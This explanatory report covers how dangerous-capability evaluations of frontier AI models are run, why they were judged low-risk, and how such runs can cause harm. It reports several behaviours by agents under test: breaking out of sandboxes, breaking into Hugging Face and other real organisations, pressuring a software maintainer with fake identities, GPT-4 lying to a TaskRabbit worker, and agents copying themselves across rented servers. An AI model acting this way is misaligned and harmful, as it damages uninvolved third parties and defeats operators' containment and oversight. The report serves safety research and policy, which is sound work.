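# Risk assessment and safety cases for running dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models

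## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and how running one can cause harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen. AI developers run these evaluations on their most advanced ("frontier") models, usually before release, to help prevent such harm. Contractors, independent groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them too. Running an evaluation can also cause harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI found that models under test had acted against real organisations or people.

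### What the evaluations measure and what depends on them

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of frontier developers, lists the usual subjects of these evaluations: automated cyberattack, autonomous AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive its operators and undermine their control. Others test for manipulation, the ability to shift what people believe or do.

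The methods range from simple to elaborate. A developer may compare a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model already judged safe. A closer test covers a bottleneck, meaning a skill, such as practical laboratory work, that experts believe most people lack and would need to carry out a serious attack. The most realistic tests simulate a large part of the threat. In some, novices work through a harmless stand-in for the steps of making a weapon, either with or without the model's help. In others, the model attacks software in a test environment with no human guidance.

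Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be. Many have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds in advance, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards or further risk assessment. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That year, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. If an evaluation understates a model's capabilities, a developer can therefore release a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards. Bengio and colleagues find that this error has become easier to make because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

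### How evaluators test an agent

An agent is a model with tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a human approving each one, whereas a chatbot answers a question and a person decides what to do with the answer. The model only produces text. Software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the result back so the model can choose its next step.

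An evaluation run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from launch to termination. Evaluators conduct many runs. The exercise in AISI's *Incident Report* consisted of 122 runs on seven models, and the review behind Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered 141,006 runs.

Evaluators often measure cyber skills with capture-the-flag challenges, which human security specialists also use for practice. The evaluator hides a secret, called the flag, on another machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. The instructions usually don't specify how. Larger challenges take place on a cyber range, a network built to mimic a real organisation's systems.

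The agent works inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine it during the run. The containment boundary is the outermost set of controls, which keep the run from affecting real systems and people. The scope of the run is the set of systems and actions that the evaluators have authorised. An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still affect outside systems if no other control prevents it. AISI used virtual machines to keep its agents away from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. But AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and some agents used it to act against strangers.

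Evaluators want to know the most a model can do, because a capable attacker will eventually find out. Drawing out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, involves improving prompts and tools, training the model further, using more computing power and removing safeguards. Public models are trained to refuse many dangerous requests, and separate filters called classifiers block others. Both safeguards would distort the measurement, because a model that refuses to attempt an attack gets the same score as one that cannot carry it out. Determined users can often get past refusals, so the Frontier Model Forum lists maintaining low-refusal models, used only for assessment, as a good practice.

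Evaluators differ in how many safeguards they remove. AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. The models in the July evaluation that ended in a break-in had reduced refusals and no production classifiers, according to OpenAI (2026). The models in Anthropic's three incidents kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a public release. In a later assessment of the models' behaviour, Anthropic called this arrangement standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic also concluded that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

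### The risk a test reveals and the risk of running it

Suppose a model completes a hard cyber range. This shows that criminals could use the model for serious attacks if the developer released it without safeguards. That risk comes from the model's ability and would exist even if nobody had run the test. The developer can lower the risk by withholding the model or adding safeguards.

Running the test creates a different risk, that the agent breaks into someone's server during the attempt. This risk falls on people who may never have heard of the evaluation, and it exists even if the developer never releases the model. Only the way the evaluator designs, confines and monitors the run can reduce it.

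An evaluator has to judge the danger of running an evaluation before seeing the score. This risk is easy to confuse with the risk of releasing the model because a low score suggests that both are low, since a model that cannot break into a simulated network is unlikely to break into a real one. Anthropic wrote that safety testing comes before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". Reducing one risk can also increase the other. Stronger elicitation makes the evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it puts a more dangerous agent in the sandbox. Cancelling the test protects outsiders from the run, but the developer then doesn't know what the model it is about to release can do.

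An evaluation run can lead to a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has imposed. This definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The limits may be implicit, so an agent told only to capture a flag can cause a control incident by looking for the flag on a stranger's machine. The event counts even if no outsiders are harmed. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows instructions planted by a hacker, because the hacker directed it.

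### Routes from a run to harm

The best-documented way an evaluation can cause harm is for an agent to act against outside systems or people. In 2026, agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into three organisations that Anthropic did not name. In AISI's exercise, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), an article by a software engineering researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, stresses that such harm can reach organisations with no part in training, testing or hosting the model. NIST, NSA and CISA also mention harms that need not involve hacking, where agents move physical equipment, contact outsiders or make payments without authority.

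An agent can also damage the evaluator's own systems. OpenAI's models broke through parts of the company's research environment before they reached the internet. Such damage could extend to the records of the run, leaving the evaluator unable to trust the result or reconstruct what happened. Lu therefore places the evidence where the agents cannot alter it.

An evaluation can also cause harm by exposing the model, or the keys that give access to it, to theft. The agent itself could be the thief. Under the US guidance, evaluators should watch for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model unobserved. Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents. People could also steal the model or the keys. Evaluations often involve contractors, and each contractor with access gives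 thieves another target. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to a restricted model through a vendor's environment. No evaluation run was at fault in that case, but an evaluation contractor may hold similar access, sometimes to a version of the model without its safeguards.

Some runs produce material that is itself dangerous. A successful cyber run may leave a working attack on an unfixed flaw, and a biological test may yield usable instructions. OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which OpenAI then had to report to the maker. Transcripts can also be sensitive. Anthropic planned to publish one in redacted form and held back the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to use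 safe stand-ins for harmful tasks and to contain dangerous outputs.

### Why testing an agent becomes a search

Lu contrasts agents, which can change their approach in the middle of a run, with ordinary software, which stays the same after a failed test until a developer alters the code. After a failed attempt, an agent can make a new plan, try another tool, look elsewhere for information, or hand part of the work to another agent. If it needs a tool that does not exist, it can write one. Evaluators often invite this by specifying the outcome and leaving the method open.

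The evaluation then becomes what Lu calls an optimisation process rather than a passive measurement. Repeated attempts and feedback from the environment push the agent towards any method that works. If the goal specifies only the outcome, the agent can meet it by the method the evaluators intended or by one that involves somebody else's computer. If the intended method is blocked or too hard, internet access becomes useful for reaching the goal. A simulated target therefore gives little protection when the agent can find a way to reach a real one.

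Lu's argument is conceptual, without experiments, but the events of July 2026 fit it well. OpenAI reported that its models used substantial computing power to find a way to the internet in pursuit of a test solution. Still, pressure to find some path does not determine which path an agent takes. AISI identified out-of-scope actions in only 10 of its 122 runs, and one of Anthropic's three models stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. The task's design, the environment's openness and the model's training all affect how often the search goes out of scope.

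The search also affects where controls can go. The operator of a public product wants to block every unsafe action immediately, but an evaluator may need to let an unsafe attempt continue because what the agent does next is part of the measurement. Lu therefore relies on an outer boundary that stays in force while the evaluator relaxes controls inside the sandbox. At that boundary, a simple rule can block the public internet even if no one understands the agent's plan, since checking one specific condition can be easier than solving the task. Lu concedes that this is not true of every safety property.

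### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases gained prominence in Britain after the 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Regulations of 1992 required operators of offshore installations to submit one to the regulator, and the nuclear and rail industries use them too. The operator has to explain why the operation is safe, not just show that it followed a list of rules. For an evaluation, the "system" is the whole run, including the agent, its tools, goal and compute budget, and the environment it runs in. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, panel member Lu pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny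 and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warned that these may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

### Timeline

- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4 after the nonprofit Alignment Research Center had tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources.
- November 2023: Governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK launched the institute that is now AISI.
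- February 2025: Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations, starting with a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges.
- February 2026: Bengio and colleagues warned that reliable testing before release had become harder.
- April 2026: The earliest of the runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations took place; Anthropic found them in July.
- 16 July 2026: Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, as Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, recounts.
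- 20 July 2026: OpenAI revealed that it had shut down a separate internal deployment after a model slipped out of its sandbox, according to Booth.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its own models, under evaluation, had broken into Hugging Face.
- 28 July 2026: AISI detected and stopped agents that had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic disclosed its three incidents.
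- 2 August 2026: The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers.
- 21 September 2026: The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its assessment of the Hugging Face breach.
- October 2026: NIST, NSA and CISA issued their guidance, and the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches.
- 4 December 2026: Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies.
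- 6 December 2026: The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

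## Why evaluation runs were judged low-risk

Evaluators rarely published a full account of why they thought a run was safe. Their reasons are scattered across descriptions of test set-ups, interviews and, since July 2026, incident reports. Together, they form an argument with seven premises.

1. The model is too weak to do serious harm. This is an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe in some use because it lacks the skill to cause the harm. It needs evidence about the model as the evaluators will actually run it, with the same tools, prompts and training, from people who tried hard to bring out its abilities.

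2. The sandbox holds. The evaluators must have configured it the way they think they did, it must withstand an agent of that strength, and any connection they leave open must be harmless in the agent's hands. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists failures at three developers: OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, and misconfigured test environments let models at Meta and Anthropic reach the internet.

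3. A person supervises. That person has to see an action before it takes effect, understand it well enough to recognise a danger, and be able to stop it in time. Reading the transcript the next day doesn't count.

4. Runs are short and cheap. This limits the damage only if serious harm takes longer than the run and nothing the agent leaves behind keeps working afterwards. Evaluators also have other reasons for keeping runs short. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, told the podcaster Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that the most realistic test might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. METR looks for shorter tasks to stand in for it.

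5. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, keeps it within scope. For this to be true, the model has to infer limits that nobody wrote down and respect them even when they stand between it and the goal. It also has to do so in the configuration under test, which may have weaker refusals than the public one.

6. The run adds little to the risk of training and releasing the model. This needs a developer who really is going to release the model, in a form at least as dangerous as the one in the sandbox.

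7. The information is worth the remaining risk. Somebody must be able to act on a bad result, by delaying the release or strengthening the safeguards.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which examines the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, concludes that evaluators should treat scope, network access, privileges, monitoring and stopping conditions as part of an evaluation's security claim. This means stating and testing several of these premises instead of assuming them.

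### The 2023 evaluation of GPT-4

People first argued in public about the safety of such a test in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) team that later became METR, had tested early versions of the model. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive on its own by earning money, renting computing power, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown.

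The researchers connected GPT-4 to software that let it run commands on a cloud server and hand tasks to new copies of itself. Their prompt gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. They first asked the model for plans and judged whether they could work. Then they tested individual steps, such as using money in a cryptocurrency wallet to rent and set up a server, and fed the real output of each command back to the model. When it failed, they sometimes corrected its mistakes to see how much further it would get.

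A researcher stepped through the model's actions and mediated its contact with outsiders. GPT-4 had no browser, so a person clicked and read web pages on its instructions, according to Barnes in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a 2023 interview. For phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password, the targets were volunteers or ARC staff playing a part. In some cases the researchers told the model that a crime had succeeded and watched what it tried next.

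Some outsiders did not know they were part of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, gives an example. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. An ARC researcher pasted the model's messages into the chat and would have taken over if the model had been about to give the worker a bad experience.

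OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were "ineffective" at replicating on their own. A fuller report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), followed in December. The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and tested each on 12 tasks. The agents completed the task in nine of the 48 runs. All four found a password in a file system, and some made a phone call or looked up a fact online, but none finished any of the eight harder tasks. One agent, told to phish a student who had consented, researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing login page and got stuck in a loop while trying to put it online. The researchers concluded that the agents were "far from capable" of autonomous replication.

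In these runs, a person approved every browser action and was told to stop if the agent was about to contact someone who had not consented. For routine commands, the experimenters sometimes let the agent take several steps without approving each one, if they judged those steps to be low-risk.

The 2023 case for safety therefore rested mainly on the model's weakness and the person watching it. The sandbox contributed less, since the agents used real online services and, for some tasks, real accounts. Alignment training contributed almost nothing. Barnes said that alignment "isn't currently good enough to be a significant factor keeping models safe", and the researchers overrode the models' refusals.

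### Christiano's comparison and the objections to it

After OpenAI published its account, readers of an online forum on AI safety asked whether the test had been reckless. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, agreed that ARC had to be careful with work that resembled gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. He expected the trade-offs to become more important with more intelligent models and riskier methods such as fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). But given how ARC had run this test, and that OpenAI was about to release the model, he thought the evaluation was much less likely than the release to lead to an AI takeover. The training of GPT-5 worried him even more. He believed people faced a much larger risk from underestimating models and unknowingly putting themselves in danger than from an accident during a test.

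One critic compared ARC's test to discovering a new strain of Ebola and spraying it around an airport's baggage check to see whether a pandemic followed. The critic argued that a responsible scientist would use a biosafety level 4 laboratory, the most secure kind. ARC had used cloud servers and uninformed people, but the critic would have wanted a machine with no network connection.

A defender of ARC replied that the test was better compared to moving a virus from a wet market into a high-security laboratory. Thousands of people at OpenAI and its business customers had already been talking to GPT-4, most of them with less caution than ARC, and the public would soon join them. The defender also corrected the critic's claim that ARC had let GPT-4 copy itself to another server. One of the tasks was instead to set up a different, open-source model on a new server.

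Neither analogy fits very well. A virus in an airport spreads without anyone's help, whereas GPT-4 could reach TaskRabbit workers only through a researcher who chose to pass its messages on. A level 4 laboratory meets a fixed standard regardless of conditions outside, whereas the defender, when pressed, said that ARC's security was strong relative to what came before and after it, and could still improve. That supports the claim that the test was safer than the release, which is weaker than the claim that it was safe.

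The critics also doubted that the supervisor could recognize unsafe actions. One asked how an ARC employee would know which messages were safe to send if a very capable AI could make plans that people don't understand. Another asked what would happen if the model wrote code in a programming language that the researcher couldn't read. The defender answered that if GPT-4 could manipulate ARC's staff, it would already have manipulated somebody less careful, perhaps an OpenAI employee with access to the weights. This answer is reasonable for a model that many people have already used without incident, but it doesn't apply to the first test of a new model.

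The critic did not think GPT-4 was dangerous but worried about the precedent, because the same procedure could be fatal if applied to a later model that was dangerous. This objection has held up best, because by 2026 evaluators were running far stronger agents, and in AISI's exercise no one approved the actions one by one.

Researchers recognised the hazard in 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper Christiano co-wrote that year, warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself "could end in actual proliferation". It asked evaluators to set up safety protocols "where necessary" and said that tests should not introduce unacceptable levels of risk, but it did not define what level would be unacceptable.

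### The oversight committee

ARC Evals also set up a board to check its own judgement. Barnes said in June 2023 that the team would have to make its case to the board before running experiments, in case team members were being unreasonable because they were "excited to play with the models".

METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* announces a committee to advise ARC Evals on the activities with the most potential for catastrophic damage. The committee could criticise ARC Evals in public but could not legally bind it. ARC Evals accepted responsibility for imposing risks on society only when those risks were small compared with the risks that AI developers imposed and came with commensurate benefits.

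Few evaluators had anything like this committee, and its power to criticise in public gave it some force. The standard is less reassuring because it compares an evaluator's risk with the risk developers take. If developers become more reckless, more risk counts as "small", and an evaluator can take more of it without breaking its promise.

### The comparison as an inequality

Let T be the expected harm from the test and R the expected harm from releasing the model, where expected harm means the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it is. Christiano's claim is that T is much smaller than R:

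T ≪ R

This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk an activity adds to what would exist without it. If the public is about to get the model anyway, a supervised test of the same model adds little. But the inequality does not show that anyone should run the test. For that, the test has to prevent more harm than it causes. If R′ is the expected harm from release once the developer has seen the result and responded to it, the condition is:

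T < R − R′

Suppose that releasing a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and testing it has a 1-in-100,000 chance. If the test result lets the developer remove a tenth of the release risk, the test prevents ten times as much risk as it adds. If the developer would release the model unchanged whatever the result, the test only adds risk, even though that risk is a hundred times smaller than the risk of release.

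ARC's defenders also considered the second condition. The defender quoted above put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 80%, the chance of one resulting from an ARC test at far below 1%, and the chance that ARC's testing would save the world at more than 1%. These numbers were one person's guesses, but these are the right quantities to compare. ARC Evals' promise of matching benefits is also meant to address the second condition.

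The benefit for GPT-4 itself was probably modest. OpenAI did not give ARC the final version of the model or let it fine-tune the versions it had, and said that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it to judge the released model reliably. Kinniment and colleagues later found that the released version completed a few more tasks than an early one. A frightening result might still have stopped the release, but much of the value lay in learning how to test later models, and the team called its set of tasks a pilot.

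### Where the comparison fails

A developer may never release the model, in which case R is zero and the evaluation's risk cannot be small by comparison. This matters in practice because the OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 involved an internal model. An evaluator could compare the evaluation's risk with the risk of internal use instead, which is also real. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a developer endangers the public just by holding a powerful model or using it internally, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and agents may pursue goals that nobody intended. One more sandboxed run may add little risk if hundreds of agents based on the model already work inside the company with broad access, but the evaluation may be the riskiest use of the model if the developer has locked it away because it looks dangerous.

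The comparison also assumes that the evaluators test roughly what the public will get. This was close enough to true in 2023. Refusals were easy to override, and other people were already building tools that turned GPT-4 into an agent, so ARC's version was not much more dangerous than what users would soon have. By 2026 the gap between tested and public versions had widened. AISI noted that the models in its incident were not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and Anthropic concluded that its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. A model can be fairly safe to release with its safeguards on but dangerous to test with them off, in which case T may be larger than R.

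Barnes's team worried less about its work when it was not very dangerous compared with what everyone else was doing with the models. But she said evaluators might sometimes be the main people training a model to behave badly, and then the comparison would no longer be a reason to worry less. She suggested using harmless behaviors as stand-ins. For example, to find out whether developers can train out hidden deception, researchers could teach a model to make snide remarks in its private reasoning and see whether training its visible answers removes them.

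Finally, the inequality counts total harm, regardless of who suffers it. The evaluator and the developer choose to run the test and get the information from it. The person whose server an agent attacks gets nothing directly and had no chance to refuse. METR objects on similar grounds to developers who build models in secret, because they put the public at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". The public as a whole does benefit if the test keeps a dangerous model off the market, and that may justify a small risk spread over many people. It is harder to justify the test to the maintainer of a software project whom an agent has spent days trying to deceive. Someone else's release of a product doesn't give an evaluator permission to harm a stranger, even slightly. In ARC's test, the phishing targets had agreed to take part and the TaskRabbit workers had not, although the likely harm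 to the workers was trivial.

### Circularity

An evaluator who calls a run safe because the model is weak relies on an estimate of the capability the run is meant to measure. The run is most useful when the evaluator doesn't know whether the model can do the dangerous thing, which is also when this inability argument is least reliable.

Evaluators can look at the previous model's results, start with easier tasks and gradually increase the difficulty. Barnes recommended that developers scale up their models in small steps and check at each one, so that any surprise would be small. But Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, and that better scaffolding or fine-tuning might produce much more competent agents from the same models. Barnes told Filan a year later that the field still lacked good evidence of upper limits on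 what a model could do, though sudden jumps from a clever new prompt had been rarer than her team expected. Elicitation adds to the uncertainty because it can make the agent stronger than it was in the tests used for the estimate.

An error in that estimate also affects the other premises, so they are not independent layers of protection and several can fail together. A simple sandbox may hold a weak agent, and a supervisor can follow the agent's plans. A weak agent's runs also stay short, partly because it breaks down. In the 2023 study, more than half of one agent's failed tasks ended in a repetitive loop. An agent that is stronger than expected can test the sandbox harder, do things the supervisor doesn't understand and keep working productively for much longer.

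Early in 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organisation Redwood Research, expected arguments based on a model's inability to do dangerous things to fail over the next year. Lawrence Chan of METR said developers would instead argue that a model cannot do such things while people are watching it closely. Both were talking about releasing models, but the reasoning applies to test runs too. An evaluator can avoid circular reasoning by assuming before the run that the model will pass the test, and then asking whether the remaining protections would be enough.

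### The AI Security Institute's admission

AISI reached a similar conclusion after its agents acted against real people and organisations. It now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and says that good containment should hold even if the model tries to get out.

AISI's earlier reasoning had relied on several of the seven premises. It did not tell its agents to use the internet only for downloading tools, or to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In 2023, Barnes had refused to rely on alignment training, and a person had approved every action in the browser. Three years later, AISI was relying partly on that training and had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI wrote that it had judged the trade-off acceptable for earlier generations of models,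 but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

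## How the risk differs between kinds of evaluation

Which of the seven premises matters most depends on what the model can access. A model answering written questions cannot break into a server, while an agent with open internet access can reach almost anyone. Studies on people put the participants at risk. A model that researchers have trained to be more dangerous is a separate case, because it can do harm long after the test if someone steals it.

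### Written questions

In the simplest evaluations, researchers ask a model questions and score its answers. One example is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) groups it with benchmarks that cover factual knowledge and short tasks.

In a question-and-answer evaluation the model has no tools, so the risk comes from what the text contains, especially if the safeguards are off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information about pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The evaluator's safety case therefore depends on keeping the questions and answers from people who could misuse them, and hardly at all on whether the model is well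 aligned.

### Simulated environments

In a fully simulated environment, an agent can run commands and attack machines, but every machine is part of the test. The AI Security Institute, for example, tested seven models on two custom-built cyber ranges. The realistic harm is that an agent reaches something outside the simulation, so safety depends almost entirely on the sandbox.

A sandbox can also contain clues about the world outside. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such knowledge could help an agent if another control failed.

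Evaluators can test even self-replication largely in simulation. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from 2025, covers the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet: obtaining model weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping its access. The institute ran the tests in a sandbox and simulated outside services where it could. In one task, the agent signs up for a cloud account with simulated email and text-message checks. In others, it tries to persuade simulated people to give it money.

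The institute also tested the skills separately, so no run required an agent to carry out the full process of escaping and spreading. This made the runs safer but the results less conclusive. A model that fails some of the parts probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still fail at the full process.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process. Most runs used two containers (walled-off software environments) on a single server, connected by an isolated network. The isolation was incomplete, since some agents downloaded model weights from Hugging Face's public site instead of copying them from the first container.

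For their last experiment, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a public internet address. They set up the three targets themselves and gave the first agent one prompt. Over the next 2 hours and 41 minutes, the agent and its copies spread to each target in turn without human intervention. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have attacked more machines. Safety depended more on the agents keeping to their assigned targets and on the researchers stopping in time than on a closed network.

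### Agents with internet access

An evaluator who allows limited internet access, perhaps to a few sites for downloading software, has to show that a capable agent couldn't use any of the permitted connections to cause harm. With open access, there may be no technical barrier between the agent and third-party servers, in which case the safety case relies on alignment training and human monitoring.

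AISI's July exercise had open internet access, so even a sound argument about the sandbox would not have shown that outsiders were safe. The trade site IT Brief UK reported that some agents went out of scope even when they had a valid route to a solution. Evaluators disagree about whether cyber tests need the live internet, but a run that uses it needs a much stronger safety argument than one on a closed range.

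### Studies on people

Some evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help, and others measure what a model can persuade people to do. Hong and colleagues ran an evaluation of the first kind in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the safety classifiers off. The participants worked without guidance on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, which together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

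Participants could have had accidents or gained skills they might later misuse. To protect participants, an ethics board approved the protocol, and all participants gave written consent and completed biosafety training before starting. They could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. To protect the public, the researchers used human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease. They also kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that completing all five would not produce anything dangerous. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two of the study's funders were each represented on that board.

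Most of the safety came from using harmless materials. Even if the models had turned every novice into an expert, the result in the laboratory would have been more of a harmless virus. However, the novices would have kept their new skills, and laboratory rules cannot undo that.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people exchanged text messages with either an AI model or a human. The persuader argued for a position on British policy in three of the experiments and, in the fourth, encouraged the participant to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children.

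The main risk to participants in such a study is that a model misleads them or changes their views in a way they would not endorse. Ethics bodies at the Oxford Internet Institute and AISI approved the research. The participants were adults who gave informed consent, earned about £12 an hour and could end the conversation after the second exchange. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed participants again, which let them check whether any change in opinion had lasted.

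The data poses a different risk to the wider public, because transcripts labelled with how much each conversation changed someone's mind could help train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, both for that reason and because transcripts often contain personal data.

Consent and low stakes made this study acceptable, but both would be harder to secure in a test of outright manipulation. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) describes studies at Google DeepMind in which a model tries to gain a participant's trust, maintain a lie or talk someone into acting against their own interest. Researchers can't fully explain a deception in advance without spoiling the test, so they have to limit what the model can get a participant to do. Agents in AISI's July exercise also tried to persuade people, but those people had not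 agreed to take part and nobody had limited the stakes.

### Models trained to be more dangerous

Removing refusals reveals what a model can already do, but further training can give it new skills. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training gpt-oss further at OpenAI before the company released its weights for anyone to download. They wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone else did the same after the release. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges.

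People often compare this work to gain-of-function research. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises the US government's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. The two fields are alike in that researchers deliberately create a hazard to learn about it before someone else produces it. Both also produce methods that others could follow. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, adds that code published online may end up in the training data of later models.

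The comparison is weaker on three points:

- **Copying.** A pathogen reproduces by itself, and an infected worker can carry it home without knowing. A model does nothing until someone runs it on suitable hardware, which makes an accidental escape less likely. That protection weakens once an agent can break into machines and install itself. Air and colleagues note that nobody can contain such an agent at a single point, because someone has to disable every copy.
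- **Theft.** A thief has to get a pathogen out of a building and keep it alive. Model weights are a file, which a thief can copy from another country while the original stays in place, so the owner may not notice.
- **Speed.** A dangerous pathogen can remain dangerous for decades, but ordinary models may overtake a specially trained one within months. The versions that Wallace and colleagues trained were already less capable than o3, another OpenAI model. Theft then matters less as time passes, but the test also gives less warning.

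Biologists also face more formal checks. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that everyone involved in a project must review it and attest that it is not in a prohibited category before work proceeds. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page says that potentially dangerous work must go to both an institutional review body and an independent one. For AI, the new US policy sets up a group to monitor developments in biology but bans nothing, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists warned that restricting carefully regulated biology research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Cancelling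 an AI evaluation could similarly leave people less prepared for the dangers it would have tested for.

One way to reduce the risk is to build fewer such models. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *Improving the safety of AI evals*, advise evaluators to learn what they can from cooperative models before testing misaligned ones. A cooperative model asked to try to escape a sandbox can reveal many of the holes a misaligned one would, but it has no goals of its own to pursue if it gets out. They concede that a benevolent model may not want to escape, and that a weak one may not try unless it is misaligned. Their advice mostly concerns a model's goals, whereas Wallace's team was increasing a model's skills. Training a model to have both those skills and bad goals would be the hardest to justify.

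### Security and outside evaluators

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why specially trained models need stronger security. An evaluation can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators may gain that advantage by training the model for dangerous tasks or by using a version without safety training. If attackers steal that model, the evaluators lose their advantage and the evaluation can no longer rule out misuse.

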